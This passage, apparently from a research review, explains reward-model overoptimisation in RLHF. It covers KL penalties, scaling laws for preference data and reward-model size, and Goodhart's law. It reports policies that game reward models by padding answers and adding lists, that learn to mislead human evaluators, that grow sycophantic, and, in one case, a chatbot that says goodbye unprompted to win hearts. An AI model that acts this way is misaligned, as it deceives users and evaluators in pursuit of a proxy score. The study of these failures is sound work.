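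A policy can also change in ways that affect neither score, such as a shift between two equally good phrasings, and these changes still add to the KL divergence. The same KL divergence therefore represents different amounts of optimisation for PPO and best-of-n. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO began with a larger gap between the scores than best-of-n but reached a higher peak gold score.

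A KL limit that works well for one reinforcement learning algorithm could stop another too early or too late. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared PPO with GRPO on a policy with 9 billion parameters. GRPO moved the policy significantly further from its starting point, yet the two algorithms' average benchmark scores differed by no more than 0.3 points in all four comparisons.

### Policy size and the KL penalty

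Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger policy finds a proxy's errors sooner by optimising policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxies. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The experiment compared only two sizes, so it could easily have missed a gradual trend.

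*Does RLHF Scale?* found the same shrinking benefit in much larger models. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average gain on reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Stronger policies may have had less room to improve on those benchmarks. The comparison doesn't show whether they also exploit a reward model's errors more, because it had no equivalent of the gold score.

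Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, which developers often add to prevent overoptimisation, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run early. They trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy of the same size, with penalties of different strengths. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point. At a given KL divergence from that point, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, so it widened the gap between them.

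Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings (hyperparameters), and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, which slows its movement away from the starting point even without a KL penalty. They didn't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty. The experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty can fail to make optimisation safer at a given distance from the starting point, but weaker evidence that this happens with every algorithm and setting.

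### What changes with human judges

The riddle also shows a weakness of the simulation. The gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48, although most people would call "a sponge" the right answer. Because the experiment defined the gold score as the truth, a proxy that learned this mistake would have counted as accurate. Gao and colleagues named this as their main limitation.

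Replacing the gold model with people doesn't completely remove the difficulty, because people also approve of wrong answers. In one experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), on question answering and programming, the reward was correctness itself. The policy's answers became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Training with an ordinary, imperfect reward raised approval much more, and evaluators also accepted more wrong answers. Human ratings can therefore keep rising after correctness has stopped improving.

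Even so, the rise and fall does appear with human judges. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) collected preferences from crowdworkers and trained a reward model on them. They optimised a 7-billion-parameter policy against it using PPO, best-of-n and a method that trains the policy on its own best-of-n answers. In separate comparisons, crowdworkers judged the resulting answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The rate at which they preferred the optimised policy's answers rose with the proxy score up to a point and then declined.

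The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4 in place of the crowdworkers, both to label the training data and to judge the results. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but measured quality no longer declined with further optimisation. In this version, choosing the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than PPO, whereas human judges preferred PPO. A developer who relied on the GPT-4 results would have picked the wrong method and optimised for too long.

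Dubois and colleagues suspected that the crowdworkers' inconsistency explained the difference. A single crowdworker's choice differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for repeated GPT-4 judgements. When the team simulated 13 different annotators and reversed a quarter of their labels at random, the rise and fall returned. Noisy labels make a worse reward model, so quality would peak earlier. But noise can't be the only cause, since Gao and colleagues saw a decline even though their gold model's labels contained none. Because their simulation left out this noise, it may have overstated how far a developer can safely optimise against a reward model trained on human labels.

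Choi and colleagues tried to predict the curve of human ratings before any optimisation. They took datasets in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories, and used 30% of the items to estimate the first two terms of the gain. They then gave more weight to the high-scoring items among the other 70% and measured how much the average human rating rose. The two-term prediction was more accurate than one using the first term alone, so the curve's bend could be measured in real human ratings.

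This test covers only the very beginning of the curve. It stopped at a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, and even choosing the better of two answers reaches about 0.19. Choi and colleagues say that a downward bend in this range doesn't predict a later collapse. In a small experiment with actual training, where a reward model scored quality, the gain was only about half of what the idealised calculation gave at the same KL divergence.

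### Larger models and newer rewards

Evidence from larger models is less direct, but several experiments show a similar pattern. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Shen, Liu and colleagues trained models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters at ByteDance. In an early run on six million prompts, the overall test score peaked at around step 3,500 and then gradually declined. Performance in mathematics, creative writing and instruction following improved at first and later got worse.

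How long test scores kept improving varied with the source of the reward. Scores peaked at around step 2,100 on tasks where the reward came from a conventional reward model, or from a model that compared each answer with a good earlier one. They improved until about step 2,800 when the comparison was with a known correct answer, and were still improving at the end of training when a program could check the result. The tasks also differed, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

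Shen and colleagues also read some of the answers. On about 90% of the newly collected prompts, the reward model scored the policy's answer above a reference answer chosen from the starting policy's best attempts. Many of these higher-scoring answers were worse than the reference, and the problem became more common and more severe as the score rose. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same reversal in summaries five years earlier, though Shen and colleagues inspected answers and did not report a measured human preference curve.

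*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows a clearer curve with a different kind of reward, based on written scoring criteria. During training on medical questions, the ground-truth score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 it had fallen, while the proxy score had climbed to 72%. On science questions, the ground-truth score fell 22 points from its peak. These tests used prompts unlike those in training, and the damage was greatest on such prompts.

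However, an imperfect reward does not always lead to a decline. If a proxy gives every answer exactly one point too many, its ranking is still perfect, so best-of-n works as well as it would with the true scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a similar example and summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select answers without training the policy. In that analysis, quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors. Quality can also level off. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, most reasoning scores improved quickly and then barely changed, although the reward continued to rise.

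The largest test with real users had a mixed result. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether users of Meta's chatbot would give an answer a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy, giving this reward no weight, a small weight or a larger weight alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

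Harder optimisation still improved the outcome that the reward model was built to predict. The small weight increased heart reactions by 9.7% (95% confidence interval roughly 1% to 19%), and the larger weight increased them by 28% (19% to 37%). The first figure is uncertain because only about one message in a thousand received a heart.

Other measures got worse. The score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. The most heavily optimised policy also began saying goodbye to users who had given no sign of wanting to leave, because people often use a heart to close a conversation. Han and colleagues considered the smaller weight the better compromise.

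## How much do more preference data and a larger reward model help?

The reward model affects how far real quality rises before it starts to fall. Developers can improve the reward model by collecting more comparisons or training a larger network. But the return on data shrinks fast, and the best current estimate is that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. No similar law is known for size, but in one direct test a reward model with 72 billion parameters was much harder to exploit than one with 7 billion.

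### The experiments of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured both effects in their simulation. They trained proxies of different sizes on the same comparisons, then optimised the same policy against each one. Their formula for reinforcement learning, gain = d(a − b·log d), fitted all the proxies with the same value of a. The value of b, which reflects how strongly a proxy's errors reduce the gain, fell smoothly as the proxies grew.

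Small reductions in b help a lot. In the earlier example, where a = 1, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises the gain at the peak from 1.79 to 2.24.

The team also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size barely beat guessing. Giving each answer a 50% chance produces a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, while the models' average loss was 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. Beyond about 2,000, all the models improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. But the larger models needed about as many comparisons as the smaller ones to do clearly better than guessing. Other results inside OpenAI contradicted this last finding, so it may be specific to this set-up.

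Training for longer on the same comparisons was no substitute for new ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons, which take as many training steps as one pass over 8,000, gave a gold score no higher than a single pass over the 2,000.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, because a and b changed less regularly with the amount of data than with reward model size. They found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, even if they differ in size and amount of data. If that is right, a developer can lower the loss with either a larger reward model or more data, whichever is cheaper.

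Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic trained seven reward models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on about 140,000 comparisons of chatbot answers (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). Ranking accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of both the amount of data and model size, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. The larger models also held up better under optimisation. The team tested this by training separate reward models on two halves of the data, optimising a policy against one and scoring its answers with the other.

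Average accuracy probably overstates the benefit of more data or a larger reward model when the policy is already good. Bai and colleagues found that reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both answers scored highly, and a well-trained policy produces mostly such pairs.

### Why the return on data shrinks

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed the missing law for data. They proved that, in a simplified model of fine-tuning, the gain in real quality is at most

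σ√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL budget, the developer's limit on the average KL divergence from the starting policy. σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The model assumes a huge pool of possible answers. Each answer's quality is drawn independently from a normal distribution, and each answer has a probability p of suiting the prompt. Someone picks M pairs from the pool without knowing the answers' quality or which prompt will come up, and a label records which answer in each pair is better. The policy then receives a prompt and has to choose a suitable answer.

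The first half of the proof shows how the KL budget limits improvement. The starting policy samples answers without any information about their quality, so its answers are average. To do better, the trained policy must move probability towards good answers, and very good answers are rare. Raising the mean of a normal distribution by t standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least t²/2 nats, so a budget of K nats allows an improvement of at most √(2K) standard deviations, the limit described earlier.

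The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels carry no information about the rest of the pool, so the expected quality of any other answer is only average. At best, the labels would reveal the exact quality of every compared answer, and the policy would choose the best one that suits the prompt. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are suitable. The largest of N draws from a normal distribution is typically no more than about √(2·log N) standard deviations above the mean, which gives the limit. Noisy labels can only make the choice harder, so the limit holds for them too.

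Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the effective limit. The table shows the limit set by the data, assuming only for illustration that 1% of the pool suits each prompt. The last column is the KL budget at which the two limits are equal.

| Comparisons | Largest possible gain, in standard deviations | Matching KL budget, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 6,000 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 30,000 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
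| 300,000 | 4.2 | 8.7 |
| 3,000,000 | 4.7 | 11.0 |

Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset that comes close to the upper limit. Given M comparisons, they take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which ranks all the chosen answers. With 300,000 comparisons, this ranks 774 answers. If the labels are noisy, the share of comparisons that each answer wins gives a good enough ranking. The policy then picks the best-ranked suitable answer from a random sample whose size depends on the KL budget. When both the dataset and the KL budget are large, this achieves at least 1/√2, or about 71%, of the upper limit.

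The model's weak point is its assumption that the quality of each answer is independent of the others. A real reward model is useful because it generalises from the answers in its training data to new ones. The theorem makes more sense if each "answer" in the pool stands for a type of answer that can recur across prompts, with p as a crude measure of how often it recurs.

### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation like the one from 2022, with newer models. A 4-billion-parameter policy generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena. A public 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth and labelled 300 pairs of answers per prompt. The team trained proxies with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on increasingly large subsets of these comparisons, from 600 to all 300,000.

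The policy wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and each proxy picked the best of n answers for values of n up to 8,192. For each number of comparisons, the measured gain was the highest average ground-truth score that the picked answers reached at any n. The team also repeated the analysis with a different optimisation method, reweighting the 8,192 answers as an ideal policy under a KL penalty would.

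The curve a + b√(log M), with a and b fitted separately for each setting, closely matched the measured gains. With noise-free labels, its R² (the share of the variation that a formula accounts for) was between 0.970 and 0.992. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, R² was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for growth proportional to √M and 0.571 for growth proportional to M.

Label noise made the fit only slightly worse. In a second set of runs, with the two smaller proxies, the team drew each label at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, so the better answer usually won. This changed 33.6% of the labels, about twice the error rate estimated earlier for a single InstructGPT labeller. R² was between 0.947 and 0.963 in these runs.

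The experiment gives weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990 under best-of-n, and it fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy (0.954 against 0.951). For the larger proxies without noise, the square root fitted significantly better, but the difference was small. The two curves are hard to tell apart because log M only doubles over the whole range, from 6.4 to 12.6, and the square root is nearly a straight line over that range.

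On either curve, extra data helps little once a developer has a lot. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) only from 2.53 to 3.55. Doubling the data to 600,000 would double the labelling bill but add less than a tenth of that increase. Repeating the whole improvement would take 150 million comparisons if the gain grows with log M, and about 1.2 billion if it grows with √(log M).

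The experiment behind these figures did not train a policy. It only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already written. The largest value of n corresponds to 8 nats, much less than a long reinforcement learning run can reach. The labels came from a reward model, so the results don't directly measure human preferences. The team added data by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs, whereas the InstructGPT comparisons had far fewer pairs per prompt. The same number of comparisons spread over more prompts might well help more.

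### Setting the KL budget

The theorem also implies that the KL budget, which sets how hard to optimise, should grow with log(pM). If the budget is too small, the policy doesn't use all the information in the comparisons, but if it is too large, the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

For best-of-n with large n, the KL divergence is about log n − 1, so a KL budget that grows with log M means n should grow in proportion to M. Ten times as many comparisons justify drawing about ten times as many answers, which adds 2.3 nats to the KL divergence.

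The rule doesn't give a starting KL budget, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. A developer would have to find a good budget by testing the policy at one data size, then adjust it as the data grows. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a tenfold increase in data may justify more than 2.3 extra nats. Aouad and colleagues left policy training for future work, so the rule is best treated as a reason to optimise cautiously when there are few comparisons.

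### Millions of forum votes

Paid labelling rarely produces more than about a million comparisons, but public forums contain many more. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) built about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each pair, they took two replies to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as better. They then trained reward models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on these pairs.

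The choice of forum strongly affected the reward model's accuracy. In a preliminary test with 800,000 pairs from each source, a reward model trained on StackExchange scored 84.4% on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Training only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board gave 83.3%, although most of the benchmark is unrelated to mathematics.

In tests of whether a reward model detects planted factual errors, or well-written answers that miss the question, the loss fell steadily with more data at all three model sizes. In tests with a known right answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, the benefit of more data depended on the model's size. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on every test as the data grew, the smallest improved on none, and the 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder ones.

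In tests of people's or GPT-4's overall preferences, more data did not steadily improve reward models of any size. Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Some of the judges liked length and formatting, and the reward models relied less on these with more training. When the team corrected for style, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests. More data still didn't help, and they could not explain why.

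The same conflict appeared when the reward models chose the best of 256 answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy. On Alpaca Eval, a benchmark in which a language model judges which answer people would prefer, the 72-billion-parameter reward model did best after training on 600,000 comparisons. On Arena Hard, whose judging instructions call for concise answers, the same reward model kept improving up to 10 million comparisons. The amount of data needed therefore depends partly on whose preferences the developer wants to satisfy.

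Forum votes may be most useful for training a reward model before it is trained on a smaller, carefully labelled dataset. The next table shows Arena Hard scores when 7-billion-parameter reward models chose the best of 64 answers. Each was trained on one of three public preference datasets, with or without earlier training on the forum votes.

| Preference dataset | Comparisons | Without forum votes | With forum votes |
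|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 67.9 | 72.1 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 72.4 | 74.6 |

With the forum votes, 7,000 careful comparisons produced a better result than 100,000 comparisons from another source without the votes. The datasets differ in quality as well as size, so the rows don't isolate the effect of more data. Still, without the forum votes, a hundredfold increase in comparisons from the first row to the last added only 6.5 points.

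The forum-trained model gave less encouraging results when the NVIDIA team that built the Nemotron-Cascade models later tried its 72-billion-parameter version as a starting point for their own reward model. It was ahead early in training, but an ordinary language model of the same size caught up and finished slightly higher on RewardBench, at 95.2% against 94.1%. A large model with a good preference dataset may therefore gain little from millions of extra votes.

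### Larger reward models

In December 2025, the same NVIDIA team reported one of the few tests of reward-model size that used full reinforcement learning. The team trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on its preference data. Their accuracy on RewardBench rose with size, from 92.0% to 95.2%. The team then used these reward models to train copies of the same 7-billion-parameter policy.

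The largest reward model produced the best policy on Arena Hard when the benchmark corrected for length and formatting. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's score depended heavily on whether the benchmark made that correction because, as the training curves showed, the policy was earning higher rewards by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model, which also gave about 3% higher accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems. Scores on coding benchmarks differed by less than 1%.

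Training was also harder to keep stable with a small reward model. In early runs with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, training collapsed after about 350 steps even with a KL penalty. The team then changed how it averaged the loss over words and squeezed the rewards into the range from −1 to 1. These changes extended stable training to 950 steps and raised the Arena Hard score from 46.6 to 50.8. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter policy without any of these measures, including the KL penalty, and lost no performance. A small reward model saves memory, but the extra tuning may therefore offset some of that benefit.

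The size comparison used the same recipe for every reward model, and it worked well for the largest. Tuning the recipe separately for the smaller ones might have narrowed the gap. But the longer answers are good evidence that the small reward model had an error the policy could exploit, and that the large one had less of that error.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested size with a different kind of reward model and training method. Their reward models were language models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters that judged which of two short stories was better. At each step, a 4-billion-parameter policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and direct preference optimisation made the policy more likely to write stories like the one picked. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, labelled the smaller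 judges' training data and served as the ground truth.

Making the judge larger continued to improve the policy even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Among judges that gave only a verdict, going from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters raised the policy's rating by 163 points, averaged over the five best checkpoints of each run. On the rating scale used, that difference means winning about 72% of comparisons against the policy trained with the smaller judge. A trend fitted across all the runs with verdict-only judges showed a gain of 136 points for each doubling of the judge's size. The pattern was less regular for judges that wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. Among these, the judge with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than the one with 14 billion.

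These ratings may exaggerate the benefit to human readers. The judges, the policy and the ground truth all came from the same family of models, so a larger judge may simply have been better at imitating the larger model that supplied the ground truth. A policy could also get a high rating despite an obvious fault. When a 4-billion-parameter judge trained a policy of the same size, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak rating began with the same line. Each point in the trend comes from a single training run.

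Raychev and colleagues also varied the policy's size. Doubling it gained 176 points, more than doubling the reward model's size did. But a larger policy costs more every time somebody uses it, while a larger reward model adds cost only during training. For a model that many people will use, enlarging the reward model could still be the better investment.

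## Which reward-model errors does a policy exploit, and why?

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Training makes both kinds of answer more likely, so the policy learns from some of the reward model's errors as well as from its accurate scores. Random errors waste some of the optimisation but don't make the answers worse. Most of the damage comes from systematic errors, such as overrating answers that are long, use bullet points or agree with the user, because a policy can learn to exploit these on almost any prompt.

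### Why high scores are partly luck

Suppose a reward model's score is the answer's true quality plus a random error. The highest-scoring answer out of many is probably good, but its error is probably positive too. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the size of this effect. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and average zero, then

expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

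If quality and error have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. An answer that scores 2 then has an expected quality of 1 and an expected error of 1. If the error variance is three times the quality variance, only a quarter of the gain is real, and the same score implies an expected quality of 0.5.

The loss is smaller when compared with what a perfect reward model could achieve. The gain at a given KL divergence is roughly proportional to the correlation between score and quality, which in this model is the square root of the fraction in the formula. Equal variances therefore give about 71% of the gain from a perfect reward model, and an error variance three times the quality variance gives 50%.

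This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their 2018 classification of the law's variants, Manheim and Garrabrant call it regressional. It can't explain overoptimisation by itself, because the fraction in the formula is always positive. A higher score therefore always means higher expected quality, however large the errors are. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so at least one of the formula's assumptions must have failed in their experiment.

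### What makes quality fall

Gao and colleagues attribute exploitation mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Suppose that longer answers were better throughout the training data, where few exceeded 300 words. The reward model may learn that longer is always better. This works until the policy starts writing 1,000-word answers, which score even higher although readers would have preferred 300 words. Gao and colleagues attribute the coefficient b in the formulas they fitted to their curves mostly to such failures. It falls steadily as reward models get larger, which they interpret as growing robustness.

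A feature can also accompany quality without causing it. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and a policy can then raise its reward by adding words that carry no information. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like random error in their experiments, because the reward rises without the answer improving. Quality falls only if the feature makes answers worse, as padding does for a reader in a hurry.

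Even errors that average out to zero can make quality fall if their size depends on how good the answer is. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes such a case. Quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of answers whose quality is between −1 and 1, and scores all other answers perfectly. The table shows what happens as selection becomes stricter.

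| Answers kept | Average quality |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| Score above 0 | 0.56 |
| Score above 1 | 0.74 |
| Score above 2 | 0.57 |
| Score above 3 | 0.34 |
| Score above 4 | 0.32 |

Answers with a true quality above 1 make up 42% of those that score above 1, but only 0.2% of those that score above 4. Almost all the others are ordinary answers with lucky errors. With even stricter selection, the average true quality slowly rises again towards 1, because ordinary answers near the top of their range need the least luck and come to dominate. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which appears to be a slip.) If the errors had been independent of quality, the average would have risen without limit.

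The classification also includes cases where the thing being measured deliberately manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger ones. That warning is more relevant now because current models are far more capable than those of 2022.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty is supposed to limit the harm from all these errors. Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error shrinks more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

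Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds t is 1/t³, so one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. If a policy gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 10 points or more, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the average rises by at least as much, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same 10-point rise would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

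Kwa and colleagues showed that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Nearly all of its answers are the same as before, so their true quality barely changes. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit.

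The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two public reward models. Starling, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, gave close to normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. An automated search for high-scoring strings found none that a policy could usefully exploit. Producing the best string 1% of the time would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

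Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered a tiny share of possible texts. Still, heavy tails probably didn't cause the declines measured so far. Kwa and colleagues think a link between error and quality is the more likely cause, although they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the public ones.

### Can any imperfect reward be safe?

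Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether an imperfect reward could ever be completely safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two.

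The robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms, but a language model has infinitely many because it can give each answer any probability. The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains all the small adjustments to some policy's probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

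This is a much stricter requirement than ranking every answer correctly. Suppose answers A, B and C are truly worth 3, 2 and 0, and a reward model scores them 3, 1 and 0. Its ranking accuracy is 100%. A policy that always gives B has a true reward of 2 and a proxy reward of 1. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time averages 1.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Ruling this out on a single prompt would require scores that equal the true values, apart from a change of scale and zero point.

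The problem remains even if we consider only policies that score well on the proxy, because the theorem covers them too. Skalse and colleagues proved that any finite set of policies has a useful unhackable proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction: the policies' behaviour must not vary along a single line. But fine-tuning adjusts probabilities continuously, so a guarantee for finite sets offers little protection.

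The theorem covers what could happen under some path of optimisation, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it as follows: a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that scores highest on the proxy has a lower true reward than the starting policy. This definition is closer to what a developer worries about, but it also means that a policy can lose most of its gain to overoptimisation without counting as hacked.

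### Length and formatting

The theorems don't predict which errors a real reward model will have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured five likely ones: rewarding length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they made 100 pairs of answers that differed in that feature and as little as possible otherwise. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had the same side effects from rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and the team compared the majority's choice with those of four public reward models (2 billion to 27 billion parameters) and three commercial language models acting as judges.

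Averaged over the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. People were slightly less likely to choose an answer that had more of a feature (average correlation −0.12), but a strong reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

The version exaggerated for length added words but little information, and the models still chose it 60.1% of the time. The evidence that policies exploit this bias towards length is less precise. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, optimised policies wrote very long answers even where people would have preferred short ones. NVIDIA's smallest reward model also led to longer answers.

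The bias was stronger for lists. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually chose it too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. The preference was already in the models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained a list, the label favoured that answer 65.5% of the time.

A modest preference in the labels can become near-universal behaviour in the policy. Labellers chose an answer with a list over one without 65.5% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.64 under the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose a reward model learns exactly this bonus for lists, and the starting policy uses them in half its answers. The optimal policy under a KL penalty would use lists in 78% of its answers at β = 0.5, and in 99.8% at β = 0.1.

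*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that biasing less than 1% of a reward model's training data was enough to give it a strong formatting bias. Best-of-n sampling and repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation both exploited that bias. The paper's explanation is that changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content. It also found strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators and GPT-4, so using different judges would not necessarily reveal the problem.

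### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it from the labels through the reward model to the policy.

Their analysis starts with the ideal policy under a KL penalty and its multiplier for each answer, e^(reward/β). Let p be the starting policy's chance of agreeing with a false belief. Let M₁ be the average multiplier for answers that agree and M₀ the average for answers that correct the user. The optimised policy then agrees with probability

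p·M₁ / (p·M₁ + (1 − p)·M₀).

Agreement becomes more common if M₁ is larger than M₀ and less common if M₁ is smaller. Suppose every agreeing answer scores half a point more than every correcting one. A policy that began by agreeing 20% of the time would then agree 40% of the time at β = 0.5 and 97% of the time at β = 0.1. Shapira and colleagues note that a policy confident of the facts changes very little, because p is close to zero. By the same formula, strong optimisation weakens this protection. A policy that began by agreeing 0.1% of the time would reach only 0.3% at β = 0.5, but 13% at β = 0.1.

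Whether a policy learns to agree more or less often depends on the average scores of agreeing answers and corrections when optimisation is weak, but can depend on a few extreme scores when it is strong. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. With weaker optimisation (β = 0.5), agreement becomes rarer. With stronger optimisation (β = 0.1), the policy nearly always agrees, because it heavily favours the few agreeing answers that score 3. A developer who saw less sycophancy after light training could therefore be wrong to expect the same from heavier training.

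Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, either as a tentative suggestion or as a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average. As predicted, increasing n in best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

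On most prompts, the reward models scored the correction higher, so optimising against them would make the policy more truthful. The overall effect depends on the mixture of prompts and on how often the starting policy agrees with the user. A policy trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its supervised starting point, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the rest of training.

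In the theory, the scores derive from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Whether they favour agreement depends on the labellers' average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. If labellers choose agreement 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time on the tenth, the average slightly favours correction. Shapira and colleagues also suspect that labellers reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they may share the misconception in it. Meta's labellers wrote their own prompts for the *Llama 2* comparisons, but none of these studies tested the idea.

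Shapira and colleagues argue that their analysis supports replacing some human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by models. But using AI labels doesn't automatically remove the preference for flattery. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, commercial language models chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The conventional reward models were closer to the human rate, although they disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of individual pairs. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer judges may do better.

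### Confident but wrong answers

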